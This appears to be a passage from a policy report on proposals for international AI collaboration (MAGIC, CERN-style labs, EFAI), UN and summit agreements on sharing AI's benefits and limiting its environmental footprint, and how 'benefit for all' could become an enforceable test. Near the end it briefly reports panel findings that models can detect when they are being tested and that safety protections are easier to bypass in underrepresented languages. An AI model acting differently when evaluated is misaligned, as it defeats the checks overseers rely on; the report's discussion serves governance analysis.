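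The Collaborative would pool money from member states and development programmes to fill these gaps. One model is Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccination in poor countries. Gavi negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies and sometimes commits to buying a vaccine before anyone has developed it. The Collaborative could similarly promise to buy a medical assistant that works in Hausa and runs on cheap phones. Companies would compete for the contract, so the Collaborative might never need to train a leading AI model itself.

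The Collaborative's whole purpose is public benefit, but Ho and colleagues doubt that it would be the best way to help. A clinic without trained staff or reliable electricity gains little from a cheap model. The Collaborative would also have to pay for education and infrastructure, and other development programmes might do that better.

A more ambitious Collaborative would give a broad coalition powerful AI of its own. States could earn membership by accepting stricter regulation or limits on military AI, and the coalition could use its systems to repair security flaws in power grids and hospitals. But a model that can find those flaws can also help an attacker exploit them, so Ho and colleagues would restrict the movement of the model's weights and might exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends. People in an excluded state would have the same moral claim to benefit as anyone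 else, so the Collaborative would need a safer way to reach them, such as health services it runs from abroad.

### MAGIC

The "AGI" in MAGIC stands for artificial general intelligence, which has no agreed definition but roughly means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. MAGIC is mainly a safety proposal. Hausenloy and colleagues worry that a model could become dangerous during training, before inspectors can test it. They want a single institution to control development from the start and to stop whenever it cannot show that the next step is safe.

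Outside MAGIC, nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Member states would order cloud-computing companies to block larger training runs. They would also withhold AI chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment from countries that refused to sign or broke the rules. Specialised systems, such as those that read medical scans, could continue.

This limit is low, at a tenth of the 10²⁵ operations above which the EU's AI Act classes general-purpose models as a systemic risk (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*). A thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would reach MAGIC's limit in 29 days. Many companies and some universities can afford that much computing, so the ban would affect far more than a few leading developers. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit further as developers learn to build stronger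 models with less computing.

Any state could join the moratorium and share in the gains, but only vetted experts could do the research. MAGIC would keep its computers off the internet, and scientists who disclosed secrets could go to prison. The early results would probably be scientific discoveries, such as new cancer treatments, which cost little to share with one more country. If MAGIC later built safe general-purpose systems, its members would divide the economic gains "equitably", but the proposal has no formula for dividing them.

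Benefit sharing is partly an incentive for states to sign. A country that stayed out would have no guaranteed share, and the chip controls would stop it from building its own systems. MAGIC would therefore provide global public benefit only if nearly every state joined or if members chose to share with outsiders.

### Laboratories modelled on CERN

CERN is the European physics laboratory near Geneva that built the Large Hadron Collider. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed a "CERN for AI" in 2017 and still favours one for safety research (Marcus, *A CERN for AI and the global governance*). Others use the name for quite different plans. The policy researcher Miles Brundage wants to merge the leading developers' work into one secure and transparent project (Brundage, *My recent lecture at Berkeley*). The think tank Centre for Future Generations wants an EU laboratory that makes trustworthy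 AI and helps Europe compete. Its *CERN for AI* puts the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over three years.

The AI Safety Project is closest to CERN's original purpose, to share equipment that researchers could not afford separately. It would have its own computers and engineers, and access to companies' models through agreements with them. Researchers would make safety findings public, while member states could own commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply. In an essay for Chatham House, Elliot Jones adds that a laboratory like this could supply tests and auditing tools that companies have little reason to pay for.

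Such a laboratory would depend on companies for access to their models. Companies may refuse because a researcher who can examine a model closely may also be able to copy it. Ho and colleagues point out that researchers can design many tests using only the model's answers. Studying a model's inner workings requires its weights, but an older, less sensitive model may be good enough. Safety researchers might also leave the companies where they can influence new systems directly. Joint appointments could reduce that loss.

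### Projects with funding or government backing

EFAI has the clearest government support. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland initiated it with the European Commission, and it launched on 2 December 2026. The Élysée puts the starting budget at more than €1 billion, including €800 million over five years from private partners such as Schwarz Digits and the American chipmaker AMD. EU approvals are still pending. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that work should begin in the second quarter of 2027.

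The governments also plan to provide 100 million chip-hours of public computing a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running constantly. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server, the total is 17 megawatts, or less than 2% of the capacity of Colossus 2. EFAI could not train the largest models nearly as fast as the leading companies with this allocation. But its founders say they want to go beyond today's language models, and testing a new method may take less computing.

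EFAI's declared aims are mostly European: technological sovereignty, keeping talented researchers and creating new companies. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* reported that President Emmanuel Macron told a Paris conference that week that Europeans were convinced "we can win this race". People elsewhere may gain a lot from open research, but only incidentally, since their needs don't set the agenda. Membership could be narrow too. Swissinfo reported that an earlier plan for an EU "CERN for AI" might exclude Switzerland, where CERN has its headquarters.

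Other European schemes have funding but do not create a joint laboratory. Nineteen EU countries plan to direct more than €10 billion to industrial AI (Krempl, *Europe's billion-euro offensive*, 2026). The EU has also invited bids for seven very large computing centres (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). Through a scheme called RAISE, donors such as Nvidia and Google DeepMind pledge models, data and computing for scientists (The Brussels Times, *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*, 2026).

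Outside the EU, Project Tapestry is exploring whether institutions can build a leading model together without concentrating the work in one laboratory. AI Productivity's *AI Alliance Launches Project Tapestry to Build Frontier AI Through Global Coalition* lists Switzerland's Apertus, India's BharatGen and AI Singapore among the participants. About 30 researchers and representatives met in Paris in May, so the project is at a much earlier stage than EFAI.

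### What carries over from CERN

Article II of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* limits the organisation to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character", rules out work for military requirements, and requires CERN to make its results generally available. These rules suit particle physics, where a rival gains little commercial or military advantage from reading about the Higgs boson, but they suit advanced AI badly. If a laboratory publishes a general-purpose model, any army can use it, even if the laboratory refuses military contracts.

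Sharing expensive equipment, as European states did at CERN, also makes sense for AI, at least for countries that are behind. No European state could have afforded CERN's work alone. The largest American technology companies already own the equipment for leading AI, so they have little need to pool it. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) recommends that mid-sized economies, which it calls "bridge powers," combine their resources, and cites CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. The reason it gives is that these countries could face withdrawn services or bad terms if they rely on American or Chinese systems, and could fall behind economically and militarily if they avoid them.

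CERN's voting rules could also work for a safety laboratory. Each member state sends two delegates, one for its government and one for its scientists, but has a single vote, and a simple majority settles most questions. Jones thinks this helps prevent any one state or special interest from taking over. But the stakes at CERN are modest, and the United States is unlikely to let a majority of smaller countries decide how it may use a system with great military value.

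Speed is another difficulty. CERN's founders took almost four and a half years to get from a public proposal in December 1949 to a ratified convention, according to Seifert's *All sounds good except when you look*. ChatGPT did not exist four and a half years before EFAI's launch. A joint AI project could at least build its equipment faster than CERN built the Large Hadron Collider, since it can add chips in batches and use the first ones while it waits for the rest.

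Seifert also suggests that the United States supported CERN partly because a laboratory without reactors would advance science while slowing the spread of nuclear weapons in Europe. He warns that much of his account is inference. If he is right, CERN owed its existence to a powerful state's strategic interests as well as to scientific idealism, and a CERN for AI may need a similar sponsor.

### What carries over from the International Atomic Energy Agency

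The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspections and keep the right to use nuclear energy peacefully. A similar bargain for AI would offer benefits to countries that accept safety rules.

Ho and colleagues mention the IAEA's fuel bank as one model for the Collaborative. The bank keeps a reserve of uranium for countries whose normal supply fails, which gives them less reason to build enrichment plants that could also make bomb material. An AI version could guarantee countries the use of a powerful model on secure computers abroad, without access to its weights, if they agreed not to train their own. An independent body would have to control the service, because countries could not rely on the guarantee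 if one government could switch it off during a dispute.

Nuclear-style inspections would be difficult to apply to AI. IAEA inspectors can measure uranium to check whether any is missing, but copying a model's weights leaves the original intact. Inspectors would have to monitor chips and large data centres instead. These are easier to find, but counting chips does not show what they are computing, and better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a dangerous model. The politics would also differ, because nuclear inspections fall mainly on states without nuclear weapons, whereas AI inspections would matter most in the United States and China.

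Some people favor an international inspectorate without a joint laboratory. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. It proposes that states first agree on "red lines" that no developer may cross, then set up a body like the IAEA to verify compliance. The essay reports that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have called for such a body and that Anthropic's has supported red lines with enforcement, though these statements do not bind any government. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes could pause dangerous development. If inspectors had that power, the safety argument for a single laboratory would be much weaker.

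### Would one training run replace five?

Pooling might also reduce environmental harm. If five developers train similar models, one shared training run could replace all five. The savings would depend on how much of the developers' electricity goes to final training runs, which produce the models they release, rather than to experiments and serving users.

Suppose five developers each use 10 terawatt-hours a year, or 50 in total. If the joint run is *k* times as large as one of the original runs, then:

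*share of electricity saved = share spent on final runs × (1 − k/5)*

| Share spent on final runs | Saved if the joint run is the same size (terawatt-hours) | Saved if it is three times as large (terawatt-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| **2%** | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| **10%** | 4 | 2 |
| **50%** | 20 | 10 |

If the partners use their combined resources to train a model five times as large, they save nothing. That is quite likely, since many supporters want to pool resources to build something bigger than any member could build alone.

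The shares in the table are assumptions. If running finished models takes 80 to 90% of AI's energy, as in the earlier estimate, final runs and experiments account for at most 20%, and cutting both by four fifths would save at most 16%. Developers that do unusually large amounts of research could save more, particularly on experiments. If experiments took 30% of the electricity in the example and a joint project avoided half of them, it would save 7.5 terawatt-hours. But experiments that test different ideas are not duplicates, and repeating an experiment can expose a mistake. Serving users would take about as much electricity as before, because people would still ask the same questions.

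A joint project also wouldn't save anything if other developers kept training models. EFAI leaves its competitors free to train whatever they like, so it adds to the number of training runs. MAGIC's moratorium would stop the largest runs elsewhere, but the owners of the idle chips might use them to serve more customers.

Switching to cleaner electricity would cut emissions more than pooling the developers' final training runs. At 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the five developers emit 20 million tonnes a year. If their final runs took 10% of the electricity, replacing the five runs with one would avoid 1.6 million tonnes. Moving all the computing to a grid as clean as Switzerland's would avoid about 18 million tonnes without requiring the developers to merge, provided that the grid had enough clean power to spare.

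None of the main proposals for joint research relies on the argument that pooling would avoid duplicated training runs. Ho and colleagues and Hausenloy and colleagues do not make it, and Scholefield and colleagues left environmental risks out of their review because the agreements they examined do not directly address them. It seems right not to rely on this argument, because the saving is uncertain and probably small. It is at most a minor advantage of a project that states have better reasons to create.

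### Concentrated power, lost competition and secrecy

A monopoly on advanced AI would give its managers enormous power. If MAGIC treated a country unfairly, that country could not turn to a rival supplier. Supporters can reply that a few companies already make decisions that affect everyone, and that an institution run by many states would be more accountable. This is a good reply as long as the institution's voting rules control what happens, but the government hosting the facility could seize the weights regardless of how members voted. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral host such as Singapore, or a network of fewer than ten laboratories. Several sites would make a seizure by one government less decisive, but would also give thieves more places to attack.

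Competition gives customers lower prices and a choice of services, and it lets researchers try to prove one another wrong. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, but they worry that competition also rewards developers who take risks, because a less restricted system is often more useful to customers. Whether a monopoly is justified therefore depends on how dangerous the systems are. If the danger is moderate, people would lose useful products for little extra safety, but slower development might be justified if one mistake could be catastrophic. The simpler version of the Collaborative avoids this choice, since it can buy from competing companies.

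The case for secrecy also depends on how dangerous the systems are. MAGIC would review research before sharing it even with scientists from its own member states. Most governments would then have to trust a small group of insiders about whether the systems were safe and whether members were receiving their share of the benefits. By contrast, a proposal in the Taipei Times (2025) for an "Airbus for AI" would have middle powers build a family of open-source models and make them freely available. That could benefit people in every country, including those whose governments had paid nothing, but nobody could recall a model that turned out to be dangerous.

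A joint project could avoid some of this conflict by publishing its discoveries without publishing the system that made them. A malaria drug can help everyone even if the model that designed it stays in a guarded building. This works less well when people need to use the model itself, as they would for tutoring. The project could offer tutoring online, but users would still depend on whoever ran the service.

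### The unwillingness of leading states

Most leading developers are in the United States and China, which Jones describes as arguably in a "new cold war". MAGIC would require both countries to restrict their own companies and share control of a technology in which each hopes to lead. Hausenloy and colleagues do not assess whether this is politically feasible, but they sketch a route in which the United States and a few other countries impose national moratoria that later become a treaty. The first countries to adopt moratoria would have to trust others to follow, or use their control over chip supplies to force them to.

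Supporters could respond that even a leading state has reason to join if it fears losing the race or losing control of the technology. Fear of an accident is the more promising motive, because a share of the benefits means little to a country that expects to win. But that fear will be weak until leaders on both sides take the danger seriously.

Another response is to begin without one or both of the leading powers. EFAI includes neither government. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership of allies led by the United States. Neither group could stop a dangerous project elsewhere, and an alliance against China could intensify the race. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* concludes that a new laboratory trying to catch up is politically realistic but would do little for safety, and that a pause combined with a merger of the leading developers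 would help but is unrealistic.

This objection is strong against a joint laboratory meant to prevent catastrophe, but weaker against one meant to spread benefits. A model from two generations ago may still teach algebra or help a nurse interpret symptoms, and it would be cheaper to run than the newest one. Members who want public benefit can therefore trail the leading companies, but they need to spend enough on languages, training and infrastructure for people to use what they build.

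## What have governments and the United Nations agreed so far?

Governments have agreed many times that AI should benefit everyone, and several times that it should do less harm to the environment. Nearly all of these agreements are non-binding recommendations, resolutions or voluntary pledges. A General Assembly resolution on AI puts political pressure on states, but no court can enforce it, and a summit declaration carries even less legal weight. The main exception is a treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024, which is written to bind the states that ratify it. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not require anyone to share AI's benefits or limit its energy use.

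The wording of non-binding texts still matters because negotiators like to reuse phrases that governments have already accepted. A resolution can also assign work to a UN body, so deleting one word may change what an agency measures two years later.

### UNESCO's Recommendation

The 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. The Recommendation includes both criteria. It says the benefits of AI should be "available and accessible to all". Its environmental part is unusually demanding. Governments and businesses are expected to assess and reduce the environmental impact of an AI system throughout its life cycle, including its carbon footprint, energy use and the extraction of raw materials. The Recommendation also says that "AI should not be used" where the harm to the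 environment is disproportionate.

That last rule sets a condition for approval, and a licensing office could in principle use it to refuse a data centre. But the member states did not define "disproportionate" or give anyone the power to refuse. They must submit the Recommendation to their national authorities and report periodically on what they have done, but they can do both without changing any laws.

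The United States, the leading AI power, did not belong to UNESCO in 2021, so it had no part in adopting the strongest environmental wording in any near-universal text on AI. It rejoined in 2023 and plans to leave again at the end of December 2026.

### The three UN texts of 2024

In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI. The United States led the drafting, more than 120 other states co-sponsored the text, and it passed without a vote (Mishra, 2024, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*). The Assembly called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that also benefits sustainable development for all. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly resolution on AI*, the resolution also stresses help for developing countries and ethical considerations throughout the lifecycle of AI systems.

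The Global Digital Compact followed in September, as an annex to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. One of its five objectives is to improve the international governance of AI "for the benefit of humanity". Governments also promised to promote "sustainability across the life cycle of digital technologies", which covers phones and undersea cables as well as AI. But they called for "context-specific" measures, which lets each government decide what its own context requires. The Compact's most practical promises were to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue.

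Days earlier, *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report by an expert advisory body appointed by the Secretary-General, had recommended similar institutions. Its first guiding principle is that AI should be governed inclusively, "by and for the benefit of all". The experts examined seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries took part in all of them, while 118 took part in none. This is a good argument for using the UN, since a country with no seat cannot press for its share of the benefits. The experts also proposed a global fund for AI, but did not recommend a new international agency. Their report is not binding, and governments first took up the panel and the dialogue, neither of which can give governments orders.

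### The Paris and New Delhi summits

About 60 countries, including China and India, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at the Paris summit in February 2025. Its priorities included widening access to AI and making it sustainable for people and the planet. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign.

Neither refusal was clearly about the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security, but it signed a separate agreement on sustainability there. The refusals are therefore weak evidence that environmental wording alone deters governments from signing.

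A year later, the New Delhi summit produced a declaration that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed by the time India published it. They included China and both countries that had refused to sign in Paris. The signatories declared that AI fulfils its promise only when its benefits are "shared by humanity". They also stressed the importance of energy-efficient AI, but offered only voluntary guidance on it. The declaration does not require governments to pay for access to AI, publish energy figures or limit data centres.

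Although the United States signed, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

### How the Environment Assembly reached its first AI resolution

The UN Environment Assembly is the UN's highest decision-making body on the environment. All 193 UN member states belong to it, and it sets priorities for the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Kenya wanted the Assembly to take up AI at its seventh session, in December 2025. *Kenya champions sustainable AI in draft resolution for UN Environment Assembly* (Naliaka, 2025) reported that Ambassador Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, presented a draft resolution in October.

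Negotiators began work on 1 December. According to *OECPR-7 and UNEA-7* (2025) by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks, one passage encouraged governments to make AI infrastructure more water-efficient and take other steps to reduce AI's water and energy use. Many delegates called this too prescriptive for a technology that is still changing. Others replied that AI's effects on water and energy were already well documented. A small group worked separately on another difficult paragraph, about standards and policies for the "end-to-end environmental sustainability" of AI systems.

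Countries also disagreed on the narrower question of what UNEP should study. The draft asked UNEP's executive director to explore the environmental benefits, risks and impacts of AI systems "across their lifecycle". Kenya, Norway, Colombia and the European Union supported that phrase. Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates wanted it removed, according to annotated drafts, and it was dropped.

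The public record does not include the three governments' reasons. Commercial interest is a plausible explanation, because all three export oil and gas and a full lifecycle study would have to examine the fuel that powers data centres, but this is only an inference. The same governments had accepted the term "life cycle" in the 2024 texts, where it described where ethical care should apply, or where governments would promote sustainability in ways they chose themselves. In Nairobi, the term would have defined what an agency was to examine.

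A dispute over finance nearly ended the talks. Saudi Arabia and Iran insisted that money for AI in developing countries should come mainly from developed ones, while the United Kingdom and the EU wanted it to come from all sources. On 10 December the chair of the main committee acknowledged there was no consensus. Delegates continued informal consultations, and UNEP's *Draft resolutions and decisions clustering* (2025) shows that the text went straight from these to the closing plenary, which adopted it on 12 December.

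| Issue | What some governments wanted | What the Assembly adopted |
|---|---|---|
| **UNEP's study** | AI systems "across their lifecycle" | AI's environmental benefits, risks and impacts |
| **Water and energy** | Encouragement to use water efficiently and reduce energy-related impacts | A general aim of minimising environmental impacts |
| **Standards** | Standards, norms or policies for end-to-end sustainability | Encouragement to promote and cooperate toward sustainable AI |
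| **Money** | Payments mainly from developed countries | Partnerships and more investment, with no named payer |

If resources are available, UNEP must now produce an "information report" on the environmental benefits, risks and impacts of AI, help governments exchange experience voluntarily, and use AI in its own work with human oversight. UNEP may still study mines, chip factories and discarded servers, since their effects are plainly among AI's impacts. But with "lifecycle" removed, governments that want such a study can no longer point to an instruction to carry it out, and UNEP may leave out the parts that are hardest to measure if it is short of money.

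The EU co-sponsored the resolution with Armenia. In Council of the EU's *Seventh session of the United Nations Environment Assembly (UNEA-7)* (2025), officials told member states that the adopted version was less ambitious than the proposal but still gave UNEP "a clear mandate". A later internal paper, Council of the EU's *Assessment of UNEA-7*, adds that the EU secured some important references in the preamble. These were modest gains, because a preamble gives the reasons for a resolution but doesn't request any action. The mandate is still UNEP's first dedicated instruction on AI, and supporters can try to widen it when the Assembly next meets in December 2027.

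In the same week that governments declined to study AI's lifecycle by name, they also declined to begin negotiating rules for mining, where that lifecycle starts. Colombia and Oman had hoped that a separate resolution on minerals and metals would start work toward negotiations on an international agreement. The adopted text instead asks UNEP to hold dialogues and specifies that they will not open a new negotiating track.

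After the texts had passed, the United States dissociated itself from all eleven of the session's resolutions, all of its decisions and its ministerial declaration. A state that dissociates itself declares that it is not part of an agreement but lets the agreement stand. Earth Negotiations Bulletin records American complaints about "bloated multilateralism", "climate change theater" and attempts to create new mandates for UNEP. Because the United States rejected every resolution, not only the one on AI, nothing suggests that weakening the AI resolution further would have won its support.

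### The Global Dialogue and the scientific panel

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, reports that more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended. The UN General Assembly had established the Dialogue by consensus. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion and cannot make rules. It will meet again in New York in May 2027.

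The United Nations says its purpose is to ensure that governance reflects all nations' priorities and that "the benefits of AI are shared by all". Environmental responsibility is much less prominent. One proposed theme covers the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI, but not the environmental ones. Delegates could still raise water or emissions, but the list did not prompt them to prepare for those topics.

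Governments' statements in Geneva showed little agreement on principles. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, a large coalition of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did Japan or Türkiye. EJIL: Talk! identifies access to AI technology, and each country's ability to set conditions on that access, as the one recurring theme that could produce commitments.

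The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report just before the Dialogue. The panel assesses evidence and, like the Dialogue, has no power over states. Even so, the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing its 40 experts, whom the General Assembly approved in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States objected that the UN had gone beyond its mandate.

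In interviews reproduced in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), the panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, discussed the report mainly in terms of AI's benefits and risks. Ressa summarised its message as great potential, real risks and increasing harm from waiting. Bengio said the world lacks "good ways to steer the benefits so that they are shared by everyone". He also warned that scientists cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Neither of them raised energy, water or emissions, nor did the two ambassadors who chaired the Dialogue. Short interviews cannot represent a whole scientific report well, but they do indicate which of its subjects the UN's leading figures on AI chose to put before governments.

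### The Antalya pledge at COP31

Before hosting the UN climate summit COP31 in November 2026, Türkiye promised to make AI's climate footprint a priority there. "We must openly discuss AI's growing energy consumption," it said in September, according to CNA's *COP31 host says AI climate footprint to be a summit priority* (2026). Türkiye released the Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge in October and formally launched it at the summit with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies.

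The COP31 Presidency's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* contains much of the vocabulary that negotiators had removed in Nairobi. Signatories recognise AI's demand for electricity, water, land and critical materials, and the need to manage AI sustainably across its "value chain and lifecycle", including electronic waste. They promise to make AI "available to all" and to support assessing and reporting its environmental impacts. Suggested actions include running more data centres on low-emission power and allocating the cost of new transmission lines appropriately.

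They also affirm that the pledge's objectives are voluntary and "create no new obligations". A government that wants to go further can tick boxes in an annex. One option is to request energy and environmental data from AI providers, and another is to "progressively require" that AI infrastructure run on zero- and low-emission energy. This requirement could be a serious rule once a government put it into law, but "progressively" sets no date, and a government that ticks the box can do nothing without breaking any obligation.

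By 16 November the pledge had 80 endorsements and 271 commitments, according to allAfrica's *COP31 Enters Decisive Week As Climate Talks Face Political Test* (2026). Companies, research institutions and civil-society groups can endorse it as well as states, so not all 80 endorsers are governments. ITU (2026) says signatories' progress will be tracked at each annual climate summit until 2030. Tracking could embarrass signatories that do nothing, if they all report comparable figures. The ITU has published guidelines for measuring AI's footprint, but the pledge makes data sharing subject to national circumstances and law.

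Campaigners wanted more than the pledge offered. The World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, titled its response *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026). In *Data centres and AI at COP31* (2026), the campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels saw the launch as a sign of how pressing the growth of data centres had become, and publicised protests calling for an immediate moratorium on large data centres in Europe. The pledge does not cap the number of data centres or their electricity use.

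The pledge was also separate from the formal negotiations, where governments failed to agree on an overall "Antalya pact". The EU, the United Kingdom and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the proposed text, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reviews the formal talks under 18 headings, from adaptation to trade, none of which is about AI.

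Later that month, members of the ITU set the agency's priorities at a conference held every four years. Gibson (2026), in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*, reports that 179 states reached consensus on subjects including AI, connectivity and space communications. The decisions set the ITU's work programme, so they affect its staff and technical groups more directly than they affect AI companies.

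### Why governments take the positions they do

The United States has changed its position more than any other major power. It led the General Assembly's first AI resolution under President Biden, but under President Trump it has opposed UN bodies that might acquire authority over AI, arguing that regulation would slow American companies and that the UN lacks the competence to govern the technology. It wants instead to spread AI through trade, and in 2025 it began a programme to promote exports of complete American AI systems. That could benefit many countries, but only those that can pay and that Washington trusts. The administration opposes environmental duties for AI and also rejects much of international climate policy.

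The EU wants both criteria in official texts and usually wants them tied to human rights. Its AI Act already regulates AI at home, so European companies would have to do less than many competitors to meet common international standards. The EU supported the lifecycle wording in Nairobi for environmental reasons, but it resisted the idea that developed countries alone should finance AI in poorer ones. It is therefore more willing to accept a precise duty to measure AI's environmental effects than a precise duty to fund AI in other countries.

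China presents itself as a partner of developing countries. In July 2024 it led a second General Assembly resolution, on helping them build AI capacity. Its 2025 *Global AI Governance Action Plan* supports common standards for AI's energy and water efficiency. Speaking in Nairobi for the BRICS group, which includes China, Brazil asked for affordable finance and faster technology transfer and rejected unilateral trade restrictions. China has a direct interest in opposing such restrictions because American export controls limit the advanced chips it can buy. Whatever its other motives, it can reasonably argue that those controls conflict with the principle that everyone should benefit from AI.

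Developing countries fear being left behind, and some worry they may never catch up, according to Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the Global Dialogue. Many of their needs are modest. In its climate plan, Sierra Leone seeks almost $7 million, partly from donors, for an AI-based weather and climate forecasting system. In Nairobi, the African Group objected to language that would allow technology transfer only on "mutually agreed terms", because the owner of a technology could then refuse to transfer it.

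Developing countries disagree about environmental rules. Kenya's delegate on AI, Faith Munyalo, wanted to trace minerals, count the water used in data centres and ask how much renewable energy from developing countries powers AI for wealthier regions. A country in Kenya's position may bear burdens at the start of the supply chain while most data centres are elsewhere. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also negotiate as developing countries in many UN settings, but they sell fuel and are building large data centres. A precise environmental rule would help Kenya make its case and could cost the Gulf states money.

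### Why "benefit for all" wins agreement

A government can endorse "benefit for all" while holding almost any view about how to achieve it. The phrase can mean exports to an American official, an end to chip restrictions to a Chinese official, and funding and training to a Kenyan official. Because it does not specify an amount or who would pay, governments can endorse it without finding out whether they mean the same thing. This helps explain how the New Delhi declaration could attract both the United States and China.

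Environmental wording is sometimes no harder to agree on than other wording. UNESCO's members accepted a detailed version in 2021, before the boom in generative AI made the duties expensive, and the Global Digital Compact passed with a general promise of sustainability. Delegates in Nairobi ran into difficulty when they tried to specify what governments should improve and what UNEP should examine. Water and electricity use can be compared between countries, and a published comparison would show which governments and companies were doing badly.

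Precise promises about benefits meet the same resistance. In Nairobi, everyone could support AI capacity for developing countries until Saudi Arabia and Iran proposed that developed countries should provide most of the money. The argument over who would pay came closer to blocking the resolution than the argument over lifecycle did. If signing in New Delhi had meant promising, say, 0.01% of national income for AI services in poor countries, far fewer would probably have signed.

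Governments can agree on more exact wording if they do not require unanimity. The Antalya signatories could include water and electronic waste because opponents did not have to sign. The General Assembly passed its climate resolution of May 2026 by a vote, despite American opposition. Both methods let willing governments set a standard that others may adopt later. But nearly half of all data centres are in the United States, so a standard for data centres will not cover a large part of their footprint unless the United States adopts it.

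## How could public benefit become a test that an authority can apply?

To apply "benefit for all" as a test, an authority must specify whose gains count, what baseline to compare them with, which indicator to measure, what threshold to set for passing, who judges, and what happens if a developer fails. Governments left out these details when they endorsed the principle. If any of these is missing, a developer can usually argue that it has passed.

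### A sample test for a large AI project

Return to the imagined company that wants to train a large model and promises free services to people in poor countries. Say that its tutoring service would cover 20 million pupils. A licensing office could set the following test, in which all the figures are invented:

| Part | Sample rule |
|---|---|
| **Population** | All 20 million pupils, including those without a phone |
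| **Baseline** | Pupils in similar districts that get the service two years later |
| **Indicator** | Reading and maths scores in the pupils' own language |
| **Threshold** | An average gain of a quarter of a school year after two years |
| **Judge** | Examiners whom the office appoints and the company cannot dismiss |
| **Consequence** | The company loses part of a $200 million deposit, in proportion to the shortfall |

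The results come only after the office has granted the licence, so the deposit gives the office something to withhold. If the pupils gain only a tenth of a school year on average, the company has reached 40% of the threshold and loses 60% of the deposit, or $120 million.

The baseline matters because scores might have risen anyway. If a lottery decides which districts get the service first, the districts still waiting show roughly what would have happened without it. An office could apply a stricter test by comparing the service with other uses of the same money. A tutor that costs $30 per pupil and adds 0.3 of a school year passes the sample test, but it fails the stricter test if spending that $30 on teaching assistants would have added 0.5.

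### How a company could game it

The easiest way to game the test is to change which pupils are counted. Suppose 4 million of the pupils have a phone and gain half a school year, while the other 16 million gain nothing. The average gain over all 20 million is a tenth of a year, which fails the test. The average over users is half a year, which is twice the threshold. The company will want to count only users, and it will have excellent data on them.

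It could also neglect small languages, since a large gain for French speakers can hide a failure in Wolof. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI found substantial performance gaps in many underrepresented languages, and that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some of these languages. The office could therefore require a minimum gain in each language group, measured by tests that native speakers helped write.

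The company could also manipulate the evidence. Citizen Digital's *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them* reports that the same panel found that government experts mostly see the test data developers choose to share, and that models can detect when they are being tested. Examining the pupils instead of the model avoids much of this problem, although the company could still train the tutor to drill children on likely exam questions. It could also close the free service the day after the exam, which the office could discourage by returning the deposit in instalments over ten years.

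A narrow test also gives companies no credit for benefits it does not measure. If it measures reading scores, a company that might have found a malaria drug would have more reason to work on raising those scores instead. This is a reason to use narrow tests for specific promises, and to avoid giving every developer a single score for how much it helps humanity.

### Resources, access and proceeds

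An authority also has to decide what it wants companies and states to share. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, which Claire Dennis and colleagues published in 2025, examines three possibilities in detail:

| What to share | How | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| **Resources for building AI** | Pooled or subsidised computing, training for engineers, open datasets | Helps malicious or careless developers; one resource may be useless without the others |
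| **Access to finished systems** | Subsidies, lower prices in poor countries, downloadable models | Misuse; dependence on a supplier; little gain without electricity or internet |
| **Financial proceeds** | Company donations, taxes that fund aid, a global fund | Resistance from shareholders and voters; disputes over who receives the money |

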